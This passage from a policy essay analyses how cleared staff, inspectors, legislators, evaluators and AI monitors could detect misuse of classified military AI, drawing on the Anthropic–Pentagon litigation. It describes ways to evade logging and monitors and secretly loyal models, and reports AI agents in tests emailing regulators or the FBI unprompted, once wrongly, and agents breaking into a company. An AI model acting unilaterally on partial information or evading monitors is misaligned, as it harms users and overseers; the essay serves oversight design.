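| Use and targets; each has a 20% chance of knowing the legal authority | 10% |
| Use only; each has a 20% chance of knowing each of the other two facts | 2% |

These figures are invented and again assume that people's knowledge and decisions are independent. They suggest that a company's promise to put cleared staff in the loop means little unless the company also explains what those staff can see.

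Company employees may still be more independent than government staff. The company nominates them, pays them, and can give them other work if they fall out with an official. But the government decides who gets a clearance and can refuse access to a particular person. A company that wants to keep its contract might also avoid nominating anyone likely to cause trouble.

### Whom may they tell?

A cleared employee who recognized misuse could not freely warn the rest of the company. Colleagues without clearances are not allowed to hear classified details, and even a cleared chief executive may lack a need-to-know. The employee might be able to tell the company's leaders only that they should end the contract. The leaders would then have to decide whether to give up a large customer without knowing the reason for the warning.

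Federal law (10 U.S.C. 4701) protects employees of defense contractors from retaliation when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing. They can report to members of Congress, inspectors general, Pentagon officials who oversee the contract, or company officials who are responsible for investigating misconduct, among others. But the law does not entitle them to give classified information to someone without the right clearance and access. It also excludes much of the work that contractors do for intelligence agencies, which a separate law covers.

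An inspector general is probably a realistic option for a complaint about an ordinary Secret program. If the complaint is about a waived special access program, few people in Congress would be allowed to hear it, and an engineer from a software company might not know who they were.

Uncleared employees can speak much more freely, but they know much less about classified use. Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. They could argue about what the government should be allowed to do with AI, as the signers of the Google letter did, but not about how it was using AI.

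### The government's case against a supplier's veto

The government argues that a private company should not decide which lawful military operations go ahead. Hegseth told Amodei at a meeting in February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. After the appeals court refused in April to suspend the ban on Anthropic, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the President and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported.

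This is a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not a technology executive, and a company that could switch off a model during a battle might get soldiers killed. Its employees would often judge an operation from partial information, so many of their objections would be false alarms. A company could also use a veto to protect its reputation or its business in other countries.

Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote publicly that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and Anthropic offered to put in its contract that it had no operational veto. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans, but Anthropic denies ever seeking a role in approving operations.

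The government's argument is weaker against letting a supplier's cleared staff see how officials use its model, because seeing an operation does not necessarily give them the power to stop it. In practice, though, a company that discovered misuse could threaten to withdraw, and the Pentagon might reasonably regard that threat as amounting to a veto.

The word "lawful" also leaves open who decides what the law allows. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses but cannot see any of them has to trust the government's lawyers, as the NSA's staff did in 2001.

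### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the supply chain designation in two courts because Hegseth had issued it under two different laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on August 27, 2026. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that nothing suggested the company would sabotage its own model.

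On September 25 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law covers the risk that a supplier may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that this does not require hostile intent, and that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about deceptive or subversive acts and that the majority's reading could apply to any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked.

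The majority's reasoning could discourage suppliers from keeping any view of classified use. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note, the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. OpenAI says it runs and updates classifiers on a working classified system, which seems to give it more opportunity to interfere than Anthropic had. The Pentagon agreed to that arrangement and may never object to it, but if relations worsened, the access that lets OpenAI check for misuse could become grounds for excluding it.

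The ruling may not be final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to grant this one because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

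### The classified work moved to other suppliers

The Pentagon began moving its classified work from Anthropic to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his forecast but does not confirm that the move is complete. The work on the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the drone-footage project, had moved months earlier, and its users now had models from OpenAI and xAI.

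Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the best model changes so often. Buying from several suppliers is sensible purchasing policy, and it could also bring in more outside witnesses if each supplier had cleared staff who could see what its model was doing.

But having several suppliers also lets an official choose the one that sees least of the work. If OpenAI's classifiers kept flagging a project, the official could move it to a model whose developer had no such checks. The phone companies that refused to help the NSA in 2001 made little difference because the agency could turn to others. So one supplier's safeguards protect against misuse only if the official cannot easily get the same work done elsewhere.

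Anthropic's employees saw nothing of the Pentagon's classified use of AI, and now they have almost no part in it. The company can still work with other agencies. In April, news outlets reported that even the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### What the Super Intelligence Office publishes

The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office is the obvious place to ask who is responsible for these systems. After the cuts to its website, the leadership page listed only the office's head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, Andy Mapes. Vincent reported that Pentagon spokespeople also did not provide an updated description of the office's structure.

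An unnamed source told her that Colonel Molly Solsbury was no longer director of the Maven Smart System, an appointment reported in August, and that several other senior jobs were vacant. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, said that reorganizations are normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail".

There may be an innocent explanation, since new offices often take time to fill jobs and update their websites. Cleared engineers who work on Maven presumably know whom to contact. But an uncleared employee at OpenAI or xAI who reads a troubling news story about Maven cannot learn from the office's website which official is in charge of it.

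## Could more people see the uses without exposing the secrets?

A thief would most want an AI program's weights and training methods, while someone checking it for misuse needs to know its uses, its targets and the legal authority behind them. If a program could show those facts to more people while keeping the weights and methods secret, it would gain witnesses with little added security risk. This works better for some kinds of information than others.

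| Information | Value to a thief | Value to someone checking for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very high | Almost none |
| Training methods and data | Very high | High for finding a secret loyalty, low otherwise |
| What the model can do | Moderate | Moderate |
| Who uses it, for what, and with how much computing power | Depends on the operation | High |
| Names of targets | High for the targets and their governments | High |
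| Court orders and legal opinions | Usually low, unless they describe a secret method | High |

An inspector can check a model's weights for tampering without seeing them. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model right after training and storing it in several safe places. Software computes the fingerprint, a short string of characters, from the whole file of weights. Changing a single number in the file produces a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights. The check would miss a secret loyalty that someone trained into the model before the first fingerprint.

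Finding that kind of loyalty requires much more access. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals, its training data, the training code and that code's change history. A rival would want the same material. AI companies already face this problem with outside reviewers. A person who knew of their past dealings told Reuters that facts needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial trade secrets, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

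### When the use is itself the secret

Suppose an agency uses an AI model to read a foreign minister's emails. A leaked log entry naming the minister would end the operation, but nobody can fully review the operation without learning who the target is.

Part of the entry may be enough to recognize misuse, though. Someone looking for illegal domestic spying mainly needs to know whether the target is American and whether a court order covers the search. They don't need to know how the agency got into the minister's account. So the program could replace foreign names with codes and leave American names readable.

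The weakness is that somebody has to decide which names are foreign. In the invented threat-ranking program, the director could label a journalist from Ohio as a foreign suspect, and a code would replace the name. To catch this, reviewers would need the power to open a random sample of the coded entries. If 50 out of 5,000 entries were falsely labeled, a sample of 200 would reveal only 4% of the names and have about an 87% chance of including at least one false entry. The reviewer who opened it would still have to recognize that the label was false.

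### What the published proposals would open up

In an essay for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo argues for openness mainly about what models can do. He used to think openness would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. He wants AI companies to publish the test scores of their best internal models and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. Companies would also publish a "safety case", a document explaining why they think they are not endangering the public, and let employees criticize it online without prior approval. They would keep the model weights secret so that terrorists could not get them.

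Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but he estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking whether the models are safe. The additional researchers would make it much harder to build AGI in secret. They might discover that a model is excellent at ranking people, but they would not see the director's lists.

Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 plan for a government-led AGI project would give a small civilian board of technical experts the same access to data centers, information and staff as contractors working on site. One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The President appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Below the board, one team would audit the project's safety practices and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe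 at each stage.

Her board would have excellent access, but she limits its authority as far as possible to technical safety. She keeps it out of decisions about how to use AI strategically, partly so that the board does not become too powerful itself. Her report also does not cover the concentration of power. A board member might therefore see signs of misuse and have no mandate to look further. Someone with the same access would need the job of checking how the AI is used.

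Forethought is the most direct about uses. It wants AI projects to share who is using AI, for what, and with how much computing power, as well as what the models can do, how developers trained them to behave, and what safeguards and risks the projects have identified. Ideally all of this would be public. Where that would endanger national security, Forethought still wants it to reach:

- a significant number of the project's employees
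- officials in the executive branch
- legislators, including several from each major party
- expert bodies, such as government AI safety institutes and independent auditors

Auditors would also check that the information was accurate and any redactions were justified. The list leaves much to be negotiated, since a "significant number" of employees could mean 20 or 2,000.

### Admitting lawyers and inspectors automatically

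The White House decided person by person which officials could know about the NSA's surveillance program, and a serious legal review began only after new Justice Department lawyers got access in 2003. A rule could remove that discretion by requiring an agency to read in the holders of certain posts on the day it creates a compartment for an AI program. These might include the agency's general counsel, a Justice Department lawyer and the inspector general.

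This adds only a few people to each compartment, and most of them already have clearances. They would need to see both the legal memos and how officials used the system.

Someone in charge of the program could weaken the rule by leaving the posts empty or filling them with friends. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Federal law also lets the Secretary of Defense stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, though the inspector general must then report this to Congress.

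Ordinary inspectors may also lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI system. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank bailout. Such an office could hire AI specialists, and its head would oversee only this project. An inspector general can demand an agency's records, while an employee has to show a need-to-know to see them.

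### Readers who see across all compartments

Another design is a small team, perhaps half a dozen people, allowed to read every compartment. A member could compare the operator's list of names with the lawyer's memo and quickly see that they did not match. The team would also need a complete register of compartments. Such a register might have exposed David Rush's invented CIA program much earlier, because his colleagues could have asked whether the program existed.

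These readers would be ideal recruits for a foreign intelligence service. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001, searched the bureau's computerized case files to check whether anyone suspected him. The program could reduce the risk by making readers work in pairs, preventing them from copying anything, and recording what they opened. It could also deny them access to the weights and training code, which they would rarely need.

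Outside evaluators who handle secrets tend to compartmentalize too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, sorts its information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that limiting who knows what also reduces the risk from its own staff. If METR assigned each employee to one AI company, nobody there would see confidential information from more than one company.

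A misuser could best evade such readers by keeping a compartment out of the register. Requiring registration to get computing power would make it harder for a hidden AI program to find chips to run on. But this would work only if the people who run the data center refused the director's order to run an unregistered program, and they might not. A misuser could also take the less drastic step of giving the readers so much material that they never reach the important part.

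### Reviewing usage logs from outside the chain of command

A legal memo describes how officials say they will use an AI system, while usage logs show how they used it. Forethought recommends that AI projects review these logs for patterns, alongside each user's role and duties. Some misuse looks lawful in a single session. For example, searching software for weaknesses is the first step in both repairing and attacking it.

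For the threat-ranking program, a useful log would record who submitted each list, when, how much computing power the job took, and the number of the court order or directive that authorized it. A reviewer could then work through four steps:

1. Find the jobs that have no authorization number, or share one with hundreds of others.
2. Look up the authorization and see which people it covers.
3. Compare them with the names on the list.
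4. Check whether the user's job gives them any reason to run such a list.

If the reviewers worked for the director, the director could tell them to skip any of these steps. They would have to work for someone else, such as a court, an inspector general or a congressional committee.

A collection of logs would also be a serious security risk, because it could contain every target's name. An experiment with civilian data suggests a partial solution. In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers study how people used Claude, but didn't let them read any conversations. The raw data and all the computing stayed on the company's servers. Anthropic says it could review the findings only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and information that could help people break its rules. The researchers could publish results that embarrassed the company. They came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, and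 each group studied about 250,000 conversations, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. The pilot covered only consumer plans, not business or government customers.

The same method could show outsiders that a growing share of a classified system's work involved Americans. It would be much worse at finding a small abuse, because the researchers released only aggregate results, and fifty journalists among 250,000 entries would be just 0.02% of the total. Somebody would still need to open individual entries to find them.

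The amount of material is another problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, spending a total of six days on site. They had so many records that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Reviewers of a busy classified system would probably have to rely on AI agents too.

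A misuser could turn off the logging, delete entries or move the work to a different model. Comparing the logs with the data center's own records would make this harder. If the chips ran for 1,000 hours and the logs accounted for only 900, someone would have to explain the other 100. Monitoring systems also have flaws that go unnoticed until someone tests them. METR reports that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. An earlier test at Anthropic had a similar result. Both systems are meant to detect misbehavior by AI, but a person trying to hide misuse might exploit the same kinds of gaps.

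### Legislators from both parties

Today's reports cover budgets and milestones. A stronger rule would let the chair and ranking minority member of each responsible committee see the usage logs and bring one cleared technical expert. Roughly 8 to 12 experts would join the members who already have a right to hear about the most restricted programs. This would also help address Senator Rockefeller's complaint that he could not evaluate the NSA's program without staff or a lawyer.

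Forethought's insistence on several people from each major party makes sense. The President can't fire any of them, but those from the President's party often have little desire to find a scandal. Those from the other party have more reason to look for one, and also more reason to see one where there is none.

Legislators are riskier readers in one respect, because they can reveal secrets in a legislative proceeding without being prosecuted. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history that Daniel Ellsberg had leaked, into the record of a Senate subcommittee, and the Constitution protected him from prosecution. An official could cite that case as a reason to tell Congress less, and so could someone misusing AI. The executive branch could also delay the experts' clearances, which it controls, and leave things out of the briefings it prepares.

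### Outside evaluators inside the AI companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he promised Anthropic would do so. Amodei wrote that such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to (*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express). OpenAI's Sam Altman called the proposal a great idea and said "we will do the same" (*Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, Prothom Alo).

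Anthropic has gone further so far. In October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Press reports differ about customer data. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says that METR cannot see it, while UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says that Anthropic can have it removed from METR's publications.

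OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on November 16. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the evaluators will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. But Mother Jones notes that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of each team and choose which employees they speak to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

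These arrangements would reveal almost nothing about classified use. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on training and how it uses models internally. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so an evaluator with an Anthropic laptop could not either, whichever report about customer data is right.

Evaluators inside a company might still discover misuse by its leaders, such as training a model to be secretly loyal to the chief executive, but they would have to look for it specifically. One of the four groups, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. That examination might miss a model secretly loyal to the chief executive, because at least one of its developers would have intended that loyalty.

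The companies worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors. According to The Indian Express, the measures under discussion in October included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The concern is reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But nervous staff would probably tell evaluators less if company employees were watching, and an evaluator who worked at only one company could not compare it with others.

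A company that wanted to hide something could weaken these arrangements by choosing a friendly evaluator or one that depended on its business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, already runs a joint business group with it. The company could also discourage staff from talking. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this.

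The idea might be more useful inside a government program, where the evaluators could see the uses. But the government would decide who got a clearance, and the agency might claim the same powers over access that OpenAI kept.

### AI systems as witnesses

The AI model receives every request that officials send it, so it could also report misuse. Forethought proposes configuring AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup, and calls this "AI whistleblowing".

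Some models have already tried to report wrongdoing in tests. Anthropic described such tests when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Testers gave the model access to a computer's command line, told it to take initiative and showed it evidence of serious crimes. In one invented case, the model tried to email regulators about a drug company's faked trial data. Anthropic warned that this behavior could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

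In a test earlier that year, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had models run a simulated vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that the business had closed, noticed that it was still paying a $2 daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. An operator with a partial view can make the same kind of mistake, but would probably ask a colleague before contacting the authorities.

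How often models report misconduct also depends on how people set them up. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues gave AI agents tasks that exposed them to staged misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Agents reported more often when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or they had a detailed workflow to follow. A misuser who writes the instructions could therefore make reporting much less likely without retraining the model.

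A model that sees only one fragment has the same problem as an employee in a compartment. If the director's office sends it a list of ID numbers and travel records to rank, nothing in the request shows that the people are journalists. It may also start each session with no memory of the last, so it would not notice that the lists were slowly moving from foreign suspects to the President's critics. A model with better memory, or a separate one that read the logs of every session, could notice this. It would then be a cross-compartment reader that works much faster than any person.

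Such a reader could also reduce the number of people who see the secrets. It might compare every list with the court orders and tell the human reviewers only that 40 names on one list had no authorization. A foreign service could not bribe it, but hackers or the official it was supposed to watch might alter it. The safest arrangement would be for people outside the program to control its instructions, updates and alerts.

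Because misuse is rare, even a fairly accurate monitor would have the same false-alarm problem as human insiders. Suppose officials make 10,000 requests a day and one of them is misuse. If the monitor flags 80% of misuse and 1% of lawful requests, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of its alerts will be right. If checking the authorization cleared 90% of the false alarms, about 7% of the remaining alerts would be right. A small team can manage ten or eleven cases a day, but reviewers might stop reading carefully if they had 100.

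### What would ten more readers add?

The 200-person program described earlier gives a way to weigh the benefit of extra readers against the risk. When each fact reached 20% of the staff, there was an 8% chance that someone would recognize misuse and act, and a 0.8% chance that a single spy would know all three facts.

Now add ten readers who see all three facts but cannot copy the weights. If each of them, like other staff, has a 5% chance of acting on misuse and a 0.5% chance of being a spy:

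- The chance that someone acts on misuse rises from 8% to 45%, a gain of 37 percentage points.
- The chance that a single spy knows all three facts rises from 0.8% to 5.6%, an increase of 4.9 points before rounding.

The gain looks much larger than the cost, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A program can have a spy whether or not anyone misuses it, while the readers can recognize misuse only if there is some. Let *m* be the chance that the program involves misuse, *d* the added chance that someone acts on it, and *l* the added chance of a leak. If acting prevents harm *M* and a leak causes harm *L*, the readers are worthwhile when:

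*m* × *d* × *M* > *l* × *L*

So *M* must be more than *l* / (*m* × *d*) times as large as *L*. If 1% of programs involve misuse, that threshold is 0.049 / (0.01 × 0.37), or about 13. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Added chance that someone acts (points) | Added leak risk (points) | How many times worse than a leak the misuse must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 37 | 4.9 | 13 |
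| 10% of programs involve misuse, instead of 1% | 37 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Each reader has a 50% chance of acting, instead of 5% | 92 | 4.9 | 5 |
| Each reader has a 0.1% chance of being a spy, instead of 0.5% | 37 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| There is an even chance that all ten are loyal to the misuser | 19 | 4.9 | 26 |
| Each reader has only a 20% chance of learning the legal authority | 9 | 4.9 | 55 |

All of these figures rest on assumptions, and the most important one, the rate of misuse, is also the hardest to measure. The last row shows the problem with partial access. Readers who see the targets but not the legal authority can leak nearly as much as fully informed readers, but they recognize far less misuse. I count their leak risk as unchanged because the target list is usually the most sensitive part.

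The harm from a leak depends on what the readers can see, so keeping the weights from them makes *L* much smaller. Helping someone seize power is plausibly far more than 13 times as bad as leaking a target list, but wiretapping a few of the wrong people may not be.

The choice of readers also matters. Three readers who each had a 50% chance of acting would raise the chance that someone acts from 8% to 88%, while adding only about 1.5 percentage points to the risk of a leak. That is a much better tradeoff than ten readers with a 5% chance each. An inspector whose job is to report misuse, and whom the director cannot fire, is more likely to act than an eleventh engineer on the program's payroll.

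The calculation leaves out deterrence, which could be the largest benefit. Officials may never submit an illegal list if they know independent readers will see it. The calculation also leaves out the risk that a loyal reader carelessly loses a document or talks too much, and it assumes that someone who acts can stop the misuse.
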